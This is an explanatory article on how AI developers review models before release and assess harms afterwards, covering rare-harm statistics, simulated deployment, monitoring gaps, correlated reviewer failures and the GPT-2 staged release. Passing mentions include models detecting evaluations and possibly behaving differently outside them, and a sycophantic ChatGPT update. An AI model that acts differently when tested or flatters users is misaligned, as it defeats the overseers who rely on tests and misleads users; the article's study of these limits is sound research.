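# Assessing the impact of AI models after release, and the limits of review before it

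## What review before release can see, and what it cannot

Post-release impact assessment is the study of how a released AI model's use affects people and society, compared with what the developer expected. It matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because one company can put the same model in front of hundreds of millions of people within days. Companies test these models before release, but some harms appear only in use, and then someone has to go back and check whether the decision to release was sound.

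Release here means making a model, or an update to one, available to people outside the company. Internal deployment means that only staff use the model. Pre-release review is the full set of tests and approvals a model passes before release, and each one is a stage. Monitoring is the continuous collection of signals from a model in use, such as flagged conversations, complaints and incident reports.

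### The usual stages

A fairly plain account of one company's review comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post that the company published after withdrawing a faulty update to ChatGPT. It is OpenAI's description of itself, as of May 2025, and it runs roughly in this order:

1. Offline evaluation. Staff run the new model on fixed sets of prompts, without real users, and score it on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
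2. Expert trials. Experienced staff spend a long time talking with the model and judge whether its manner feels right. OpenAI's informal name for these is "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests. Some are blocking evaluations, meaning that a failure stops the release. OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. Its tests for deception and for hallucination (confident false statements) served more to track progress than to stop a launch.
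4. Red-teaming. People inside and outside the company attack the model on purpose to make it misbehave. OpenAI does this for its most capable models and for risky new products, so not for every update.
5. A/B test. A small share of users gets the new version, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and their patterns of use.
6. Final decision. The company weighs the results and launches or holds back. For big launches it also publishes a system card, the document that reports the safety tests.

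The fifth stage, A/B testing, fits awkwardly in a list of steps that happen before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. By that definition, an A/B test is already a small release, in which members of the public use the model before the company has finished evaluating it.

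The stages also examine different things. An offline evaluation scores an answer or a short exchange. A red-teamer looks for an attack that works, and an A/B test measures a group's average reaction during the test. None of the listed stages tracks a person for two months or a labour market for two years.

### Four ways harm gets through

Some harms are too rare for review before release to detect reliably. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A fault that occurs once in a million answers will almost never appear in a test set of that size, but it will occur thousands of times a day in use.

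Other harms develop only over time. A user who gradually stops checking a chatbot's answers, or who comes to rely on it for company, may be worse off after a hundred exchanges that each look acceptable. A three-week review cannot observe an effect that takes eight weeks to appear, however many conversations it samples. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how users' behaviour changes in response to a system's outputs, and how feedback loops between people and systems amplify bias. At one of the workshops behind the US report, an attendee asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way people alter their own behaviour by using these systems.

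Review before release also misses uses that nobody tested. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks, and *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of them may be unforeseen during development. New uses also arise from combinations, for example when someone connects a model to a web browser or when two AI systems interact. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems. Innocent uses can surprise developers too. OpenAI conceded that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

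The remaining harm depends on how society uses the model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of screening job applications. If one firm uses a biased model, some applicants lose a chance at that firm, but if a few models do the screening across many companies, the same applicants may be rejected everywhere. No single output shows all of that harm, because much of it comes from the pattern of adoption, which does not exist before release. Raman and colleagues describe a similar problem in the courts. Speech-recognition systems make more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and once a faulty transcript becomes part of the official record, it can add to existing disparities in how courts treat these speakers.

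More testing helps with some of these problems much more than others. Larger samples make rare problems easier to detect, and testers who imagine a wider range of uses will catch some of the untested ones. Detecting slow harm would require trials that last as long as the harm takes to develop, but Vadlamani and colleagues argue that companies face strong incentives to release quickly. Testers have almost no way to simulate how society will adapt to a model.

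### The arithmetic of rare harm

Rarity is the only part of this that can be treated exactly. If a harm occurs in a share p of cases and testers run n independent tests, the chance that none of the tests shows the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still plausible after such a result is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

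Medicine has used this rule for decades. It gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when no events have been observed. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit it to Hanley, recommend it for n above 30, and urge surgeons to remember it whenever the literature reports a complication rate of zero.

If 10,000 tests of an AI model find no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%, which would be 240,000 people among 800 million users. The true rate could also be zero, and the tests cannot distinguish the two cases. The example is realistic, since the rates of distress that OpenAI later measured among ChatGPT users were also fractions of one per cent.

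By the same formula, a developer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases. With 10,000 tests the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is under 10%. Even if the harm does appear once, a reviewer may dismiss a single bad answer as a fluke.

The figure of 240,000 assumes that each test represents one user. More often, a test represents one conversation, and users have many. Prevalence, the share in which something occurs, can therefore refer to users, conversations or messages, and these shares can differ widely. If a harm occurs at random in 0.03% of conversations and each user has a hundred conversations, about 3% of users, or some 24 million people, encounter it at least once. If it instead occurs in every conversation of the same small group of users, the total is again 240,000. The tests alone do not show which case is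 closer to the truth.

Reviewers often have to judge whether an update made a harm worse, which is harder than spotting the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a harm has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, at the conventional 5% significance level, a company needs roughly 235,000 cases for each version. A service with 800 million users can reach that number in an A/B test, since 1% of its users is 8 million people. But the ratings and preferences the company counts in such a test only record whether people liked an answer, and people can like an answer that harms them.

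Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried to learn more from a small test. Their method estimates the probability that a prompt will produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did so on one attempt. A prompt that draws a refusal 999 times in 1,000 looks safe on one try but still adds to the risk in use. Across n prompts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high when n is large, even if each probability is small.

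A few of the worst prompts often account for most of that risk, and the risk from the worst prompt rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. The researchers convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The score that only the top 1/n of prompts exceed rises roughly linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to the scale of deployment.

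In trials with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 fell within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Forecasts for the single worst prompt, made over a range of test sizes, did so 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about fifty. If both numbers describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were very far off. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. The method works over at most three orders of magnitude, so a test of 1,000 prompts can forecast risk for up to a million queries, far fewer than a day's traffic.

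### Why tests seldom resemble use

All of this arithmetic assumes, as Jones and colleagues state formally, that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in real use, but usually they do not. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the industry's usual test material as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts that developers choose because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that such prompts can be narrow, or recognisable as tests. Some models can detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside it.

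A 5% failure rate on hostile prompts may greatly overstate how often a model fails in everyday use, while ten thousand clean results on such prompts put no limit on the rate of faults that arise in long, friendly conversations. The rule of 3/n applies only to the kind of prompt that the testers chose.

To address these limits, OpenAI proposes simulating the deployment. Staff take real conversations from an earlier model, let the new model write its own replies, and examine the results for new kinds of misbehaviour. They also estimate how often each kind will occur after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions in advance for 20 types of undesirable behaviour.

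This deals with much of the problem of unnatural prompts, and it looks like a real advance for common faults. But according to OpenAI's own comparison, the method represents only risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic, so it misses rarer ones. The traffic also comes from people using an older model, so it cannot include uses that people will try only with the new model. Because the method requires private conversations, most outside researchers cannot repeat it at full scale.

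### What becomes known after release

Stein and colleagues' paper on government monitoring divides the information that exists after release into three kinds. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes these more plainly as who uses AI, how they use it, and which harms it causes.

| Kind of information | Who tends to hold it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Where a model is integrated | Companies that host the model | Volume of use by industry and region; hours of downtime |
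| How people use an application | Companies that build the application | Share of requests for CV screening, therapy or medical help; access to tools such as a web browser |
| What incidents and effects follow | No single holder | Reports of accidents and near-misses; surveys of affected people; employment figures |

These kinds of information are most useful together. A rise in complaints about medical answers may mean that the model has got worse, or only that more people are asking it medical questions, and nobody can tell which without figures on use. This is why Stein and colleagues emphasize linking incidents to use. For ChatGPT this is feasible in principle, since OpenAI develops the model, hosts it and runs the application. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the records may be scattered across many small hosts or may not exist.

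Why so little of this information comes together is the subject of the US report. For it, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They sort the general obstacles into five groups:

- Methods. There are no trusted standards, measures for one use do not carry over to another, results vary from run to run, and monitoring can itself intrude on privacy.
- Visibility. A developer often does not know how its customers use the model unless they report back. Incident databases each apply their own criteria, and attendees complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.
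- Pace. Vendors add features faster than human reviewers can extend their checks.
- Incentives. Companies have little reason to report their own incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Even a willing organisation may wait months for internal approval of a field study.
- Resources. Monitoring costs computing power and staff time, and qualified people are hard to hire.

The list collects what practitioners said and wrote. It does not measure how often each obstacle actually stops anyone, so it cannot settle whether companies are unable to monitor or unwilling. Its scope is also narrower than the four kinds of harm described above. Although the report has a category for large-scale impacts, it covers only measurements of an AI system and its immediate components, not wider indicators such as economic trends. It also records a difficulty with diffuse harm that a better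 form will not fix, because an incident log can only record distinct incidents, and damage spread thinly over thousands of people may be invisible in each of them.

### Alarms and second judgements

Monitoring and impact assessment use the same signals for different purposes. Monitoring alerts people when a signal changes. Impact assessment checks whether the original judgement was right, so it requires a record of that judgement.

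Suppose a company releases a model expecting one conversation in 10,000 to go badly, and its monitoring then shows a steady rate of one in 1,000. An alarm set to detect change would not go off, because the rate is constant. Only a comparison with the original estimate reveals that the company was wrong by a factor of ten. Attendees at the US workshops noticed this gap, and one asked, "Were performance baselines established?"

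A baseline also needs an agreed measure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false alarms and called the outcome discriminatory. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group. Each side could find support in the same data because no criterion had been fixed in advance.

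OpenAI's simulated deployments meet both conditions on a small scale. The company records its predictions before release, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes repeating the measurement on real traffic afterwards to check them. The measurement covers how often the model misbehaves. Learning what happened to the people who received those answers requires a study that follows users as well as outputs.

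## Why several checks can miss the same fault

A model that goes through six stages of review meets six chances for someone to catch a fault. If those chances were independent, even mediocre stages would add up to a very reliable review. A chain of checks can fall short of that in four ways:

- Shared blind spot. Several stages miss a fault for the same reason, for example because none of them covers long conversations.
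- Reduced effort. A reviewer checks less carefully because other people check too.
- Overruled flag. One stage produces a warning, and the people who decide set it aside because the other stages passed the model.
- Bypassed stage. A required check does not take place before the model reaches people.

Nobody notices the fault when reviewers share a blind spot or put in less effort, but when a flag is overruled, somebody has noticed it and the release goes ahead anyway.

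### What the misses add up to

Suppose each of three stages misses 10% of faults, and a flag from any of them blocks the release. A fault gets through only when all three stages miss it. If the stages are independent, this happens in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases.

If the faults that slip past one stage are also harder for the next to catch, the second and third stages might each miss half of what reaches them. Then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of faults would get through all three, 25 times the 0.1% expected if the stages missed faults independently. Each stage could still miss only 10% of all faults when tested alone, so an audit that examined the stages one at a time would find nothing wrong. If there are some faults, say 2%, that no stage can detect, they will get through however many similar stages the company adds.

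Reviewers have to relax a lot before a group of them does worse than one careful reviewer. If the careful reviewer misses 10% of faults, three reviewers together do better as long as each misses less than about 46% (the cube root of 0.1), and two do better as long as each misses less than about 32%. Three who each miss 50% will together miss 12.5%.

Overruling flags can make a review with more stages weaker. Suppose three stages each miss 10% of faults, independently of one another. If any one flag blocks a release, 0.1% of faults get through. If the company blocks a release only when all three stages flag it, 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% get through, compared with 19% for two stages under the same rule and 10% for one. Few companies would write such a rule down, but discounting a flag raised by only one of the three stages is more common, and that lets through 2.8% of faults.

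False alarms tempt people to discount warnings. If each stage wrongly flags 5% of sound releases, the strict rule blocks about 14% of them. People who have seen it block several good updates will start to wonder whether the latest warning is also false.

Skipping one of the three independent stages raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 1%. Even if the company skips it for only one release in ten, the average miss rate nearly doubles, to 0.19%. If the skipped stage was the only one that could detect a particular fault, the other two will miss it.

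### Twenty-seven programs

The classic test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs every version, and the majority answer wins. If one of three versions has a bug, the other two can outvote it, provided that their own bugs lie in different places. The idea dates from 1978, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

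Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

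Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times the 127 or so expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. The test statistic was about 100, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

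Versions from different universities also failed together, so a shared classroom does not explain this. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 cases. The shared faults came from difficulties in the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with the others.

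About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One explanation they consider is that some parts of any problem are harder for everyone. Another is that ordinary testing removes isolated mistakes but leaves common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, each stage in a chain of reviews would pass on fewer faults, but those left would be harder to catch, which is the situation behind the 2.5% figure.

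The experiment used one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may provide less reliability than the theory predicts, but they did not call them useless. Some proponents of the method still attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson also cite an earlier report of common faults in about half of Europe's redundant software systems in practical use.

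Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment, however large, can justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that the most demanding uses require.

### Sagan's guards

Human checkers, unlike the 27 programs, can ease off when they learn that others are checking. Scott Sagan used this point in an argument against simply adding people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards could produce less security.

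He gave three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats the whole arrangement. A guard who secretly works for the attackers could do this, and every new recruit raises the chance of having one. The second is social shirking, in which each guard leaves the work to the others. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation takes greater risks because it feels well protected.

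Bunn (2004) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He accepted that guards affect one another's performance, but showed how much Sagan's conclusion about shirking depends on an assumed number. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added. The table shows the force's total effectiveness under each assumption, calculated as 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where n is the number of guards and e is the effectiveness of each.

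| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Five guards protect a site less well than one under Sagan's assumption, but much better than one under either of Bunn's. Bunn thought the multiplicative version more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently do not see effectiveness collapse after a handful of guards. He also described benefits of larger forces that Sagan had left out. For instance, a larger force can require two people to be present at every critical task, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. But no public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn proposed collecting some from mock attacks.

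In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error made the system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and worsened the common-mode problem. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, but this result fits the arithmetic of chained checks, in which a shared blind spot lets faults through even when every reviewer works hard.

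### How much people relax

Psychologists call this slackening social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. A group at the Technical University of Berlin has measured it in settings close to those that concerned Sagan. In a study by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant control room and handled three tasks at once. One task was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some participants did this alone, while others believed that a partner was checking the same system and that only the team's result would count.

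People working alone fully checked an average of 112 out of 144 diagnoses. Those with a partner each checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Together, each pair covered 125, which was not a statistically significant improvement on working alone. The researchers concluded that loafing can largely cancel the gain from a second person. That is a fair reading, but with so few participants the result cannot rule out a modest gain. The automation also never failed during the experiment, so there was no way to measure how many faults people would catch.

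Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, filled that gap with two experiments in which there were failures to find. People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the combined team did no better than a single person. People who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as those working alone, and their teams did better than a single person. A three-group experiment in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013) had already found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing. Participants seem to have worked harder when they expected someone to know later who had checked what.

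### When reviewers see each other's verdicts

In many reviews the second checker starts from the first checker's result. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied this with a robot as the first checker. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half the experiment's logic lay in the robot's record: it appeared to inspect each board first and marked every defect correctly for three-quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter. (The robot was a prop, and the researchers had scripted its marks.)

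On average, students who worked alone found 4.23 of those five defects (missing 15%), while students who followed the robot found 3.30 (missing 34%). Yet the students who followed the robot uncovered as much of each board, spent as long on it, and rated their effort just as high. The researchers suspect that these students looked without taking in what they saw. If so, neither logging hours worked or pages opened nor asking reviewers how hard they tried would reveal the problem.

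The robot and the students together still missed few defects. The robot missed 5 of 96, and the students who checked after it left about 1.7 of those undetected, or 1.8% of the total. Students working alone missed about 20% of all defects. If the students checking after the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, only 0.8% would have remained, but they still caught most of the defects the robot had missed. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the research team warned that motivation tends to drop much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek added that the size of the problem needs testing in real workplaces.

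The usual remedy is to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using simulated mammograms. Participants looked for a letter E hidden in visual noise among decoy Fs, and only one image in ten contained a target. Sixty people took part in the version with hidden verdicts. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets, while pairs jointly found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two solo inspectors working independently. Working in pairs caused no measurable drop in effort.

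In a second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. Solo inspectors spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from the second inspectors' time. The second inspection was still useful even though the inspectors could see the supposed partner's marks. When that partner stopped marking anything in the last quarter, pairs still found 67% of the targets, while solo inspectors found 36%.

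Other studies that Cymek summarises make a stronger case for hiding the first checker's verdicts from the second. In a chemical quality-control task, second checkers substantially reduced their checking if they saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, but not if the ratings were hidden. In both cases, pairs found more defects than people working alone. In a document-checking study, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

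However, hiding verdicts does not always prevent loafing. In the 2016 control-room experiment, neither partner learned what the other had found, but people still loafed. Those partners worked at the same time on one of several tasks, while the mammogram inspectors worked in sequence on a single task. Either difference might explain the contrasting results.

Results from medicine are mixed. According to Cymek's review, some mammography studies found that two radiologists detect slightly more cancers than one, others found no difference, and in one study the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. Another comparison found that hiding the first reading from the second radiologist slightly increased both detection and false alarms. These studies did not measure effort directly, so they cannot show whether radiologists missed cancers because of loafing or because the cancers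 were hard for any radiologist to see. The problems were easier to recognise in interview studies on double-checking drug doses, where staff felt less responsible, skipped the check under time pressure and deferred to senior colleagues.

### From the laboratory to a release decision

AI review probably shows the same effect as the programs did, but to a different degree. Stages such as a benchmark run, a red-team attack and an A/B test differ more from one another than 27 programs written to one specification, which should make their mistakes less alike. But one company designs all the stages, and its assumptions about what could go wrong shape every one of them. At Meta, for example, several departments approved chatbot rules that later caused an outcry over what they allowed chatbots to say to children.

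Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that many evaluations test a model or another component separately and neglect how the parts interact. They imagine a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that classification. The result is a formal report to the employer about a moment of stress. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how three acceptable components could together produce a bad result that testing each one separately would not catch.

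The findings on reduced effort are harder to apply to AI review, because loafing is weaker on difficult tasks and where people feel that their contribution is unique. A specialist in biological weapons and a tester of conversational tone have little reason to rely on each other, but they also provide little backup for each other. If only one of six stages can catch a given fault, and it misses 10% of such faults, then 10% get through, and the other five stages do not lower that rate. A company with specialised stages may therefore avoid loafing and still have much less redundancy than its list of checks suggests.

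The experiments are least informative about the final decision. In the mammogram study, a pair got credit for a target if either person marked it. The pairs also produced more false alarms, an average of 3.0 against 1.6 for solo inspectors when verdicts were hidden. At a company, somebody has to decide which warnings to believe while a launch date approaches and other results look good. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025, when some expert testers had misgivings about an update to its GPT-4o model and the company released it anyway. The experiments also don't cover cases where a review stage is skipped, as when Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot in India before a joint safety board had reviewed it.

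A company could measure some of this itself. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images, partly so that screeners do not get used to finding nothing. A developer could similarly plant known faults in test versions of a model and record which stages catch them. By the rule of 3/n, 120 planted faults with no joint misses would rule out a joint miss rate above 2.5%, while ruling out one above 0.1% would take about 3,000. Somebody at the company would have to think of each planted fault, so the count would leave out blind spots that everyone there shares.

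## How often developers reassess: GPT-2 in 2019 and the record since

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of a developer planning reassessment in advance. GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it, came in four sizes. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it used what developers call a staged release. It released the smallest version in February 2019 and the other three over the next nine months, and between releases it studied the effects of the versions already out.

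| 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report; a stronger detector |

OpenAI developed its release plan partly as it went. According to MIT Technology Review, it began describing a "staged release" only in May, and had until then just withheld the full code. In August, OpenAI wrote that it expected to release the largest model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. It had named in advance the kinds of evidence that could change its decision, but it set no figure for how much misuse would be enough.

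### What OpenAI learned between releases

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes research on whether readers believe GPT-2's text. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article, had it write the rest, and picked the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two larger models was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real articles.

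Hand-picked outputs make a model look better than it usually is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study with an automated pipeline and many more outputs. OpenAI published the average credibility scores in November: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. Many participants noticed errors in the articles but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

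The small final gap supported the November release, because it suggested that the largest model would add little to what people could already download. The bigger jump, from 6.07 to 6.72, was between the models OpenAI released in May and August. Someone more worried about fake news could have read the same results as a reason not to release the August model.

Researchers also tried to detect generated text. In May, OpenAI published a simple detector, tested on a set of texts that were half GPT-2's and half human, so guessing would score 50%. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. When the researchers restricted GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each point, which makes its writing more predictable, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. By November, OpenAI had a better detector that recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy, and it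 published the detector's code with that model.

That is the most direct effect of any finding on a release, though OpenAI acknowledged that the code could also help people evade detection. A detector with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose that one text in a hundred is machine-written and that the detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine-written texts. Out of 10,000 texts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged texts would be machine-written. Solaiman and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about automated detection. They expected platforms to rely more on metadata, such as how quickly an account produces text.

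The most worrying results came from the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism. Its researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and generated about 50 texts from each version. The vocabulary and topics mostly matched the ideology of the source, although some passages contradicted it. GROVER, an existing detector, recognised far fewer of these texts than of ordinary GPT-2 output. The sample was small, and the researchers did not test whether the texts would persuade anyone. They reported their results in October 2019, and OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model the following month.

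OpenAI looked for actual misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Staff found people discussing misuse, but only a few explicit plans and no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by the May release, and the people involved seemed to understand little of the technology. OpenAI cited the lack of misuse as one reason for releasing both of the larger models.

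The search of public forums would miss state-backed groups, which do not plan there, and OpenAI admitted that it could not devote significant resources to tracking them. The search also could not provide direct evidence about misuse of the largest model, because people outside OpenAI and its partners had only the smaller ones.

The tests for bias affected the documentation more than the timing of the release. Reviewers read at least 100 completions for each prompt and found, for instance, that GPT-2 tended to describe criminals as men. They found no significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest models. OpenAI published the results with advice on use.

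By November, holding the model back any longer would also have protected very little because, as OpenAI noted, others had released larger language models since August. OpenAI said that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

### Partners and critics

Kreps, McCain and the Middlebury researchers worked under agreements with OpenAI, as did teams at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The standard agreement required a partner to report on its research every four weeks and to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The partner could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

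This gave outsiders access to an unreleased model, which was generous for the time, but the company still decided who got it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey of the field, recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, because auditors might otherwise seem to risk losing their access if they shared unflattering outputs.

MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought withholding GPT-2 was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The Gradient published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. The letter argued that Photoshop had done society little damage because everyone knows that photographs can be faked, and that secrecy would delay the same kind of familiarity with generated text. The developers of GROVER argued that defenders need large generative models too, because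 GROVER was the best detector of its own output. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. In OpenAI's own tests, a different type of model was a better detector than GPT-2.

Copying further weakened the case for withholding GPT-2. Partly to show that it was possible, students at Brown University built and released a similar model while OpenAI was still holding back its largest one. OpenAI conceded that it could not stop determined people from replicating its work. A staged release only delays wider access, and the delay may be short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper on release methods, reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that the model leaked 12 days later.

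Looking back on the GPT-2 decision in 2024, Jack Clark, who took part in it at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, drew a comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison added that anyone could by then train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

OpenAI could see misuse more easily from 2020, when it opened a programming interface (API) to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. Other companies could build on the model while it stayed on OpenAI's servers, where staff could see how people used it. *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) describes what OpenAI found. Its early precautions had focused on risks such as misleading political content, but it stopped hundreds of users who were attempting a much wider range of misuse, including some kinds it had not foreseen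 and others that were more common than it had expected. OpenAI's examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

The 2019 report described discussions of using GPT-2 for spam and warned that a public interface could put such tools in the hands of unskilled people. OpenAI had therefore foreseen how people would get access and at least one of the uses. But it had misjudged which uses would be common, and it could correct that only by observing real customers.

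### A count of later evaluations

Nobody keeps a register of how often developers reassess models they have released. The nearest substitute is the dataset that Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) built for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. Between July and October 2025, they gathered 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model, including system cards, technical papers and blog posts. They then searched for later evaluations and found 248 sources. Outsiders wrote 211 of these and developers wrote 37. In 20 of the 37, developers tested other companies' models as well as their own.

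The researchers scored each report on seven topics, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for one described in enough detail to understand properly. A vague statement such as "our model can exhibit bias" earned a 1. For 390 of the judgements, two people worked independently, and they gave the same score 85% of the time.

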